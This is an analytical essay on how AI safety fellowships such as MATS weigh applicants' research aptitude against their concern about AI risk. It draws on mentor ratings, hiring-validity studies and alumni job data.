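Even a perfect prediction of mentors' average ratings wouldn't show whether programs should look for aptitude or concern, because the average combines both. Suppose Petra gets 9 each for domain skill and research execution, and 6 each for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, for an average of 7.5. Another fellow, who is slower at research but knows more about AI safety, gets 7, 7, 8 and 8 in the same categories and has the same average.

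If applicants' motivation scores predicted this average, they might be predicting only the quarter of it that measures mission alignment. That would show that committed applicants were still committed a few months later, but not that their commitment had improved their research.

A single factor accounts for most of the variance in the four ratings, which limits what looking at them separately can show. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* puts that factor's share at between 60% and 69% in the four rounds from 6.0 to 9.0. If the ratings were unrelated, the share would be little more than 25%. The observed shares imply an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

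MATS attributes this to a *halo effect*, in which a good general impression raises every rating. A mentor delighted with Petra's experiments may start to think that she must care about the mission, and one who admires somebody's dedication may judge her code more generously. But the ratings would look the same if the qualities really did go together, and they might, since a fellow who understands why a result would matter may choose better experiments.

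MATS goes too far when it concludes that predicting the average rating is essentially the same as predicting any one rating. Its table shows that a second factor accounted for 21% to 23% of the variance in every round, not the 10% to 15% given in its commentary. In the last three rounds, mission alignment was the rating least closely related to the general factor. Coding scores were almost unrelated to research execution and negatively related to mission alignment. Mentors seem to have distinguished somewhat between skill at the work and devotion to it, but not enough for the ratings to measure either one separately.

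Other measures of success don't match the mentors' ratings. Fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three rounds from 7.0 to 9.0. The grades' correlations with later publication were all close to zero. One explanation MATS offers is that the newest grading scheme includes how far a project would reduce AI risk, which is different from carrying out research well. An applicant like Hugh might do well on a plan that has to explain why the work matters and then struggle to run the experiment.

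These disagreements limit how useful any application score could be, since a score that predicted one outcome perfectly would barely predict the others. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement*, a review of medical-school admissions, explains that measuring outcomes imprecisely also hides real relationships, because it weakens correlations just as range restriction does. When the review corrected its figures for interviews, imprecision had a larger effect than range restriction.

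Mentors' ratings are no better for judging whether changes to selection have worked. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds no clear improvement when MATS added some central review in 9.0, although the average rating rose from 7.16 in 8.0 to 7.52, and the share of fellows who averaged 8 or more rose from 25% to 40%. The mentors and the applicants had also changed, and the ratings don't show whether the fellows were better or the mentors were more generous.

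### How this compares with ordinary hiring

Employers have studied these questions for much longer, with far more people. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. They concluded that earlier reviews had overestimated how well most methods do so, often by overcorrecting for range restriction.

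Range restriction shouldn't be blamed for every disappointing result. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that about 80% of the studies had tested people who already had the job. Their employers had almost never used the test to hire them, so the range of scores hadn't narrowed much, but earlier reviewers had raised the correlations as if it had. The size of the correction should depend on how strongly an organization selected on that particular measure, so range restriction matters more for MATS's coding test than for Yale's spring interviews.

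Researchers still disagree about how large the correction should usually be. *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of admissions tests, reports that Sackett and colleagues favor raising correlations by 0% to 30%, while their critics favor anything from 30% to more than 70%. Even the larger correction would barely change the correlation of 0.02 between coding scores and mentors' ratings in MATS 9.0.

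The table below compares some of the 2022 estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary. Each number is an estimated correlation with job performance.

| Method | 1998 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Interests | 0.10 | 0.24 |
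| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.42 means that even the best single method explains only about 18% of the variance in job performance. MATS's 12% and 23% are reasonable by that standard, although the comparison is loose because MATS combined several measures and the hiring estimates include corrections that MATS didn't make. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, found a similar problem in medicine. In data from five emergency-medicine training programs, the factors used to select doctors did not correlate with their performance as interns.

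Sackett and colleagues conclude from the hiring research that methods close to the job, such as sampling the work or asking about specific things people have done, tend to work better than measuring general traits. This supports using research tasks like Neel Nanda's, and it makes LSE's result with group discussions, which rests on only ten fellows, more plausible. But work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already know how to do the work, so an introductory course that tested newcomers on alignment research would mostly select those who didn't need the course.

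Organizations can also interview newcomers. Structured interviews, which ask everyone the same planned questions and score the answers by fixed standards, have more than twice the estimated correlation with job performance that unstructured ones have. A commenter with hiring experience recommended a similar approach to the Yale organizers, and added that interviewers shouldn't assign the scores themselves. However, the estimates for structured interviews vary so much between workplaces that about one in ten would be expected to fall below 0.18.

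Nothing in the table measures how much an applicant worries about the problem an employer is trying to solve. The closest entry is interests, the kinds of work a person likes. Its estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.24 while most of the others fell. It is hard to apply that result to concern about AI, because a person can have the interest without the concern, or the concern without the interest. Petra, who wants a fellowship because the problems look hard, might do very well on a test of interest in research. Lucia, who left her job because AI frightened her, may find in her first month that she hates debugging.

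## How much weight concern should carry

AI safety programs can't learn from hiring research how much to value concern, partly because few employers face the same problem. The skills needed to test whether a language model deceives its users are much the same as those AI companies use to make models more powerful, work known in the field as *capabilities research*. If Petra spends twelve weeks at MATS and then joins a team that trains bigger models, the program may have helped speed up the AI development its organizers worry about.

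### The case for wanting worried people

In 2023, MATS answered critics who thought that programs like it drew people into AI who would end up doing capabilities research. It said it had designed its outreach and selection to attract people motivated by reducing catastrophic risk. It also said it paid fellows much less than they could typically earn in industry internships, and deliberately treated the low pay as a barrier.

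Accepting low pay meets Spence's condition for a useful signal, because low pay puts off people who mainly want money more than people who mainly want to do the work. It also puts off people with debts or children, however worried they are about AI. Like other signals of this kind, the signal weakens as the rewards of getting in grow.

MATS also argued that it would matter little if a few fellows went into capabilities. It thought the good done by one more typical fellow in safety would offset the harm done by five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, partly because so many capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation. If 80 of 100 fellows go into safety and five go into capabilities, then at MATS's rate the five cancel out the work of at most one of the 80. A filter that kept out all five would do net harm if it also kept out two good safety researchers. But if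 each capabilities researcher did as much harm as five safety researchers did good, the five would cancel out the work of 25.

Much of the disagreement about filtering therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. MATS's estimate is also about typical capabilities researchers, whereas a MATS graduate hired by a leading AI company probably won't work on image generation.

Concern could also affect which problems people choose. A researcher might have to choose between writing a quick paper that improves a popular safety benchmark by a few points and spending a year finding out whether a monitoring method fails against a model that is trying to evade it. The second project may produce nothing she can publish. Someone who is worried about AI has a reason to choose it anyway, and no supervisor can check every decision of this kind. But she might also choose it out of curiosity, and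 she couldn't judge from worry alone which project mattered more.

### Does prestige attract the wrong people?

A 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued that fears of diluting the field had held back its growth while the leading AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year. In the comments, someone at MATS claimed that its standards had risen with every round. A commenter who hires for Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had obviously got worse. The commenter wrote that by the end of a recent program, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

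The commenter blamed *adverse selection*, in which an offer mostly attracts the people one least wants. Machine-learning jobs had become some of the best paid and most prestigious in the world, and MATS had become a way to get them. The person from MATS mentioned its falling acceptance rate, but the commenter pointed out that the rate would also fall if more people applied for the wrong reasons.

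Suppose a program with 100 places has 300 applicants, 200 of them committed to its purpose. A few years later it has 2,000 applicants, 400 of them committed. The acceptance rate has fallen from 33% to 5%, and twice as many committed people are applying. But if the program ignores commitment when selecting, the number of committed fellows falls from about 67 to 20.

The person from MATS said that, in their experience, the claim about half the fellows was wrong. They agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about whether fellows could carry out research, and thought this was good. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows had taken much interest. Both sides relied on their impressions of fellows they had met. MATS could get better evidence by asking everyone who finishes the program to spend twenty minutes writing the best argument that AI could cause human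 extinction, and having outsiders grade the answers.

That test would measure engagement with arguments, which was also the subject of the commenter's complaint. A filter on stated concern could make the problem worse, because it would let in Lucia, who believes the risk is high but can't explain it, and might keep out Hugh, who could explain it very well without believing it is high.

Another participant, who has mentored at MATS, didn't think caring about existential risk was a key quality for technical researchers. They preferred people who wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works, and had recently chosen fellows who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program. The Lightcone commenter then explained that they had been thinking of people they would want to hire, and felt much less strongly about the field as a whole. An organization's staff may need to share its purpose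 in a way that a fellow on somebody else's research project doesn't.

### The proposal for a stricter filter at MATS

The same worry came up in MATS's planning for autumn 2026. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* mentions an internal memo on "graduating-fellow AI safety filtering", which argued that MATS should filter more aggressively for people working on AI safety for the right reasons. "Graduating-fellow" could mean that the memo responded to how fellows had turned out, or that it proposed a check at the end of the program.

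Programs would have better evidence if they checked for concern at the end of the fellowship. MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, and by then a mentor has watched each of them choose problems for twelve weeks. But fellows who knew their funding depended on seeming worried would have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts during those twelve weeks, when discussing those doubts with a mentor would be most useful.

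The analysts' results on risk rankings and past involvement show which applicants the streams wanted, but the case for a stricter filter depends on what fellows do afterwards. A better test would be to find alumni who left safety work and check whether their applications, or their mentors' ratings of mission alignment, differed from those of people who stayed.

### What a filter on concern could cost

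Rejecting Petra for lack of concern doesn't stop her from working in AI. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have ended up in the field anyway, since the typical one was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. If Petra is heading for a capabilities job, she is one of the people a safety program could do the most good by admitting. But places are scarce, and an equally skilled applicant may already be committed to safety. That is a good reason to prefer the other applicant when the two are otherwise close, but not to reject Petra if she is much better.

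BlueDot followed up the 342 people accepted onto its 2022 alignment course and found that 105 who hadn't been working on AI safety at the start were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. When they applied, 20 of the 105 had other career plans or none. A strict filter on career intention would have excluded those 20, nearly a fifth of the course's apparent successes. BlueDot thinks most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course.

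But BlueDot doesn't report how many of those accepted had shown no interest, so it is hard to tell how likely they were to move into safety. If there were 60, a third of them did, about the same proportion as among the other participants. If there were 160, only an eighth did, compared with about half of the others. Some people with no career plan may also have already believed that AI is dangerous.

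Selecting applicants for concern also gives them a reason to fake it. Suppose 30 out of 100 applicants doubt that catastrophe is likely, and 25 of them hide it. The program rejects the five who are honest. It still admits doubters, but its staff no longer know who they are, and the fellows who might have disagreed openly have learned to keep their doubts to themselves.

MATS tries to protect disagreement among the people it admits. In 2023 it told fellows to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views, invited speakers who disagreed with each other, and housed people from different streams together. A month into the in-person program, fellows had to write a plan setting out the threat they were addressing and how their project would reduce it. This requirement makes fellows reason about the danger without requiring them to arrive afraid of it. But when choosing mentors, MATS sought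 a range of perspectives only within "the AI existential safety field", and a program can have plenty of disagreement about which research will help while having very little about whether the problem is real.

Organizers could invite Hugh to give a talk instead of training him, and they would still hear a skeptic's view. But a visitor who speaks for an hour is easier to ignore than a colleague who questions the same experiment every week, and the visitor won't do any of the research.

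Selecting for concern can also mean selecting for connections. To find motivated applicants in 2023, MATS relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety chat groups and job boards, and forums such as LessWrong, and its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. In 2026, analysts at MATS recommended telling final-stage reviewers which applicants have a referee at an AI safety organization, which would probably add to the advantage those applicants already have. Kidd hopes that AI safety can become "a much broader church", but he was writing about elite credentials, and opening the field to people without doctorates won't necessarily bring in people with different opinions.

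There is some evidence that fellowships admit people from outside the AI safety community. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships and found that only 12.4% had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand. At MATS the figure was 15.1%. These are probably underestimates, because Clay used LinkedIn profiles and people often leave less competitive programs off them. The profiles also don't show whether participants already had friends in the community.

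### Where alumni work

If many skilled but unconcerned fellows left for capabilities research, alumni surveys should show some sign of it. The available figures mostly look reassuring, but each leaves out people who may be more likely to have left.

| Source | Alumni covered | Working in AI safety | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, survey from the third quarter of 2025 | 106 analyzed, out of 123 who responded | About 95% at a safety organization | Alumni who chose not to respond |
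| Clay | 647 | About 80% | Alumni who don't list the fellowship on LinkedIn |
| MATS, autumn 2026 notice | Those who graduated before 2025 | 80% | More recent graduates |

The 95% comes from adding up MATS's figures for each round, and it should be treated with caution. By the same method, about 81% of respondents work at a "frontier lab", one of the companies building the most advanced models, so at least 81 of the 106 people would have to be in both categories. Safety researchers at Anthropic might reasonably count in both, but MATS says in its commentary that between 50% and somewhat over 80% of respondents, depending on the round, work at safety organizations. The columns may measure something other than current jobs.

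MATS gives no response rate, but a few months later it reported that it had trained 446 fellows, so perhaps a little over a quarter responded. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful. If 95% of respondents worked in safety but only 60% of the other fellows did, the share for all fellows would be about 70%.

Clay's 80% figure has different problems. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety, relied partly on AI tools and partly on his own judgement, and describes the result as directional. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship. When a commenter asked about AI companies, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni, around 30 people, worked at one but not on a safety team. That group could include lawyers and recruiters as well as capabilities researchers.

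In 2024, someone at MATS reported a similar figure, with 3.7% of surveyed alumni saying they worked on capabilities. Alumni in such jobs have less reason than others to answer a safety program's survey or advertise that they attended the program. But even if Clay couldn't trace half of the alumni, and 15% of that half worked on capabilities, the overall figure would be only about 10%.

Far more fellows seem weakly committed than end up in capabilities research. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors rated 15% of fellows at 5 out of 10 or lower for commitment, where 5 meant that a fellow was partly motivated by reducing AI risk but might switch to something else if it became too inconvenient. Most of these fellows may do no harm, or safety work may now pay well enough that staying in it isn't inconvenient, in which case their commitment hasn't been tested much.

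None of these figures shows whether people who expressed less concern when they applied were more likely to leave. The closest thing to evidence is still the 90% figure from LASR Labs, which doesn't list motive among its criteria.

Knowing alumni's job titles also doesn't settle which outcomes are good. MATS counts a safety researcher at OpenAI as a success, but the Lightcone commenter, who thinks the leading companies are centrally responsible for the danger, might not. Concern is also supposed to influence which projects people choose, and neither the survey nor Clay's dataset shows whether alumni chose the year-long project or the quick benchmark paper.

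### Yale's minimum standard

Yale's plan to accept everyone above a minimum standard could leave it with more suitable applicants than places. McCurdy and Woodside explain that the group would guarantee anyone left over a place in a later round if they applied again. Several people had taken up such offers before. The organizers liked that having to reapply also tested applicants' commitment. This is probably a fairer test than an interview question, because applicants don't have to say anything about their beliefs.

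Some applicants had to wait, and the order of priority was unrelated to merit. Students about to graduate came first because they couldn't come back later. First-years came next because they were still choosing their subjects and activities, so their plans were easiest to change.

The rule still kept out applicants whose remarks clashed with effective altruism, because the organizers thought they would "definitely not be receptive". The organizers had no data on people they had rejected for their opinions, so they had not tested this claim. They may be right about extreme cases. In reply to a commenter, they worried that a disruptive person who strongly opposed the ideas could spoil the fellowship for others, but that worry combines opinion with behavior. An AI safety course could exclude people who shout down their group and still admit Hugh, who would politely say he thinks catastrophe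 is unlikely and then listen to the answer.

Yale could promise later places because it found six volunteer facilitators, some of whom knew effective altruism only from the previous term's fellowship. MATS couldn't easily do the same. For summer 2026, 678 people reached its final stage without getting an offer. Giving all of them later places would have filled more than five rounds of 120, with no room for new applicants.

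### Other ways to select

MATS could set a low bar on motive, rejecting only people who show no interest in what the program is for. This would take little extra work, since most application forms already include a question about motive. But applicants can lie, and even a fairly accurate bar would reject more harmless people than harmful ones. Suppose five of 100 otherwise suitable applicants would go into capabilities research, and the bar rejects three of them along with a tenth of the other 95. That is about three harmless people rejected for each harmful one. Because MATS has a long queue of applicants, it could replace the people it rejected with others who are nearly as good, so the main loss would be whatever was unusual about those it rejected.

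A bar on motive could also have exceptions, just as MATS made exceptions to its composite cutoff. MATS could let a mentor take a few applicants who did outstanding work but failed on motive, and then compare their results with those of other participants.

Introductory courses and fellowships could also give concern different weights. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts introductory courses in a first stage with a "low bar" and mentored research in a second, which requires some background. It makes little sense for a course to require concern when it exists to explain why people are concerned. Fellowships offer more training and prestige, so they have more to lose from a bad choice, but applicants to them also have the most reason to exaggerate their concern. A fellowship should therefore rely more on what people have done than on how worried they say they are.

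How much weight concern should carry also depends on the role. On MATS's *Founding and field building* track, one mentor wants people with "a burning desire to make AI go well". That preference is easier to justify for founders than for most fellows, because a founder decides what a whole organization works on, while Petra might spend her fellowship on an experiment her mentor has already planned. Using separate weights for different roles would give organizers some extra work and make the rules harder to explain. It also wouldn't account for people who change roles, like a fellow who is hired to run experiments and ends up leading the team.

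Grading people's reasoning separately from their conclusions would suit Hugh best. MATS could ask applicants for the strongest objection to their own view of AI risk and have two graders with opposing views mark each answer. At ten minutes per grader for each of the 804 people who reached the final stage, marking would take 268 hours in total. Graders may still find an argument more convincing when they like its conclusion, but an answer that impressed only the grader who agreed with it would stand out. This method would not screen out people who reason well about AI risk but don't intend to do anything about it.

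Choosing fellows by lottery from qualified applicants would lower their average performance less than it might seem. MATS analysts wrote in 2026 that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy" and warned against trying too hard to perfect it. Streams ranked 189 people for summer 2026, and MATS chose roughly the top two thirds. If the rankings had a correlation of 0.25 with later performance, those chosen would perform only about 0.14 standard deviations better, on average, than people drawn at random from the 189. Mentors might refuse to give up the choice, though, and each stream would need its own draw so that an interpretability mentor, for example, wasn't assigned an economist.

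A lottery among qualified applicants also would not select for motive. If most of them are careerists, most of the winners will be too. But a lottery could help organizers find out whether motive matters. MATS could ask applicants how worried they are about AI, promise not to open the answers until after the draw, and check years later who had stayed in safety work. Applicants would have little reason to lie. If 80% of the more worried fellows stayed and 60% of the less worried did, MATS would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It could reach that number in two rounds.
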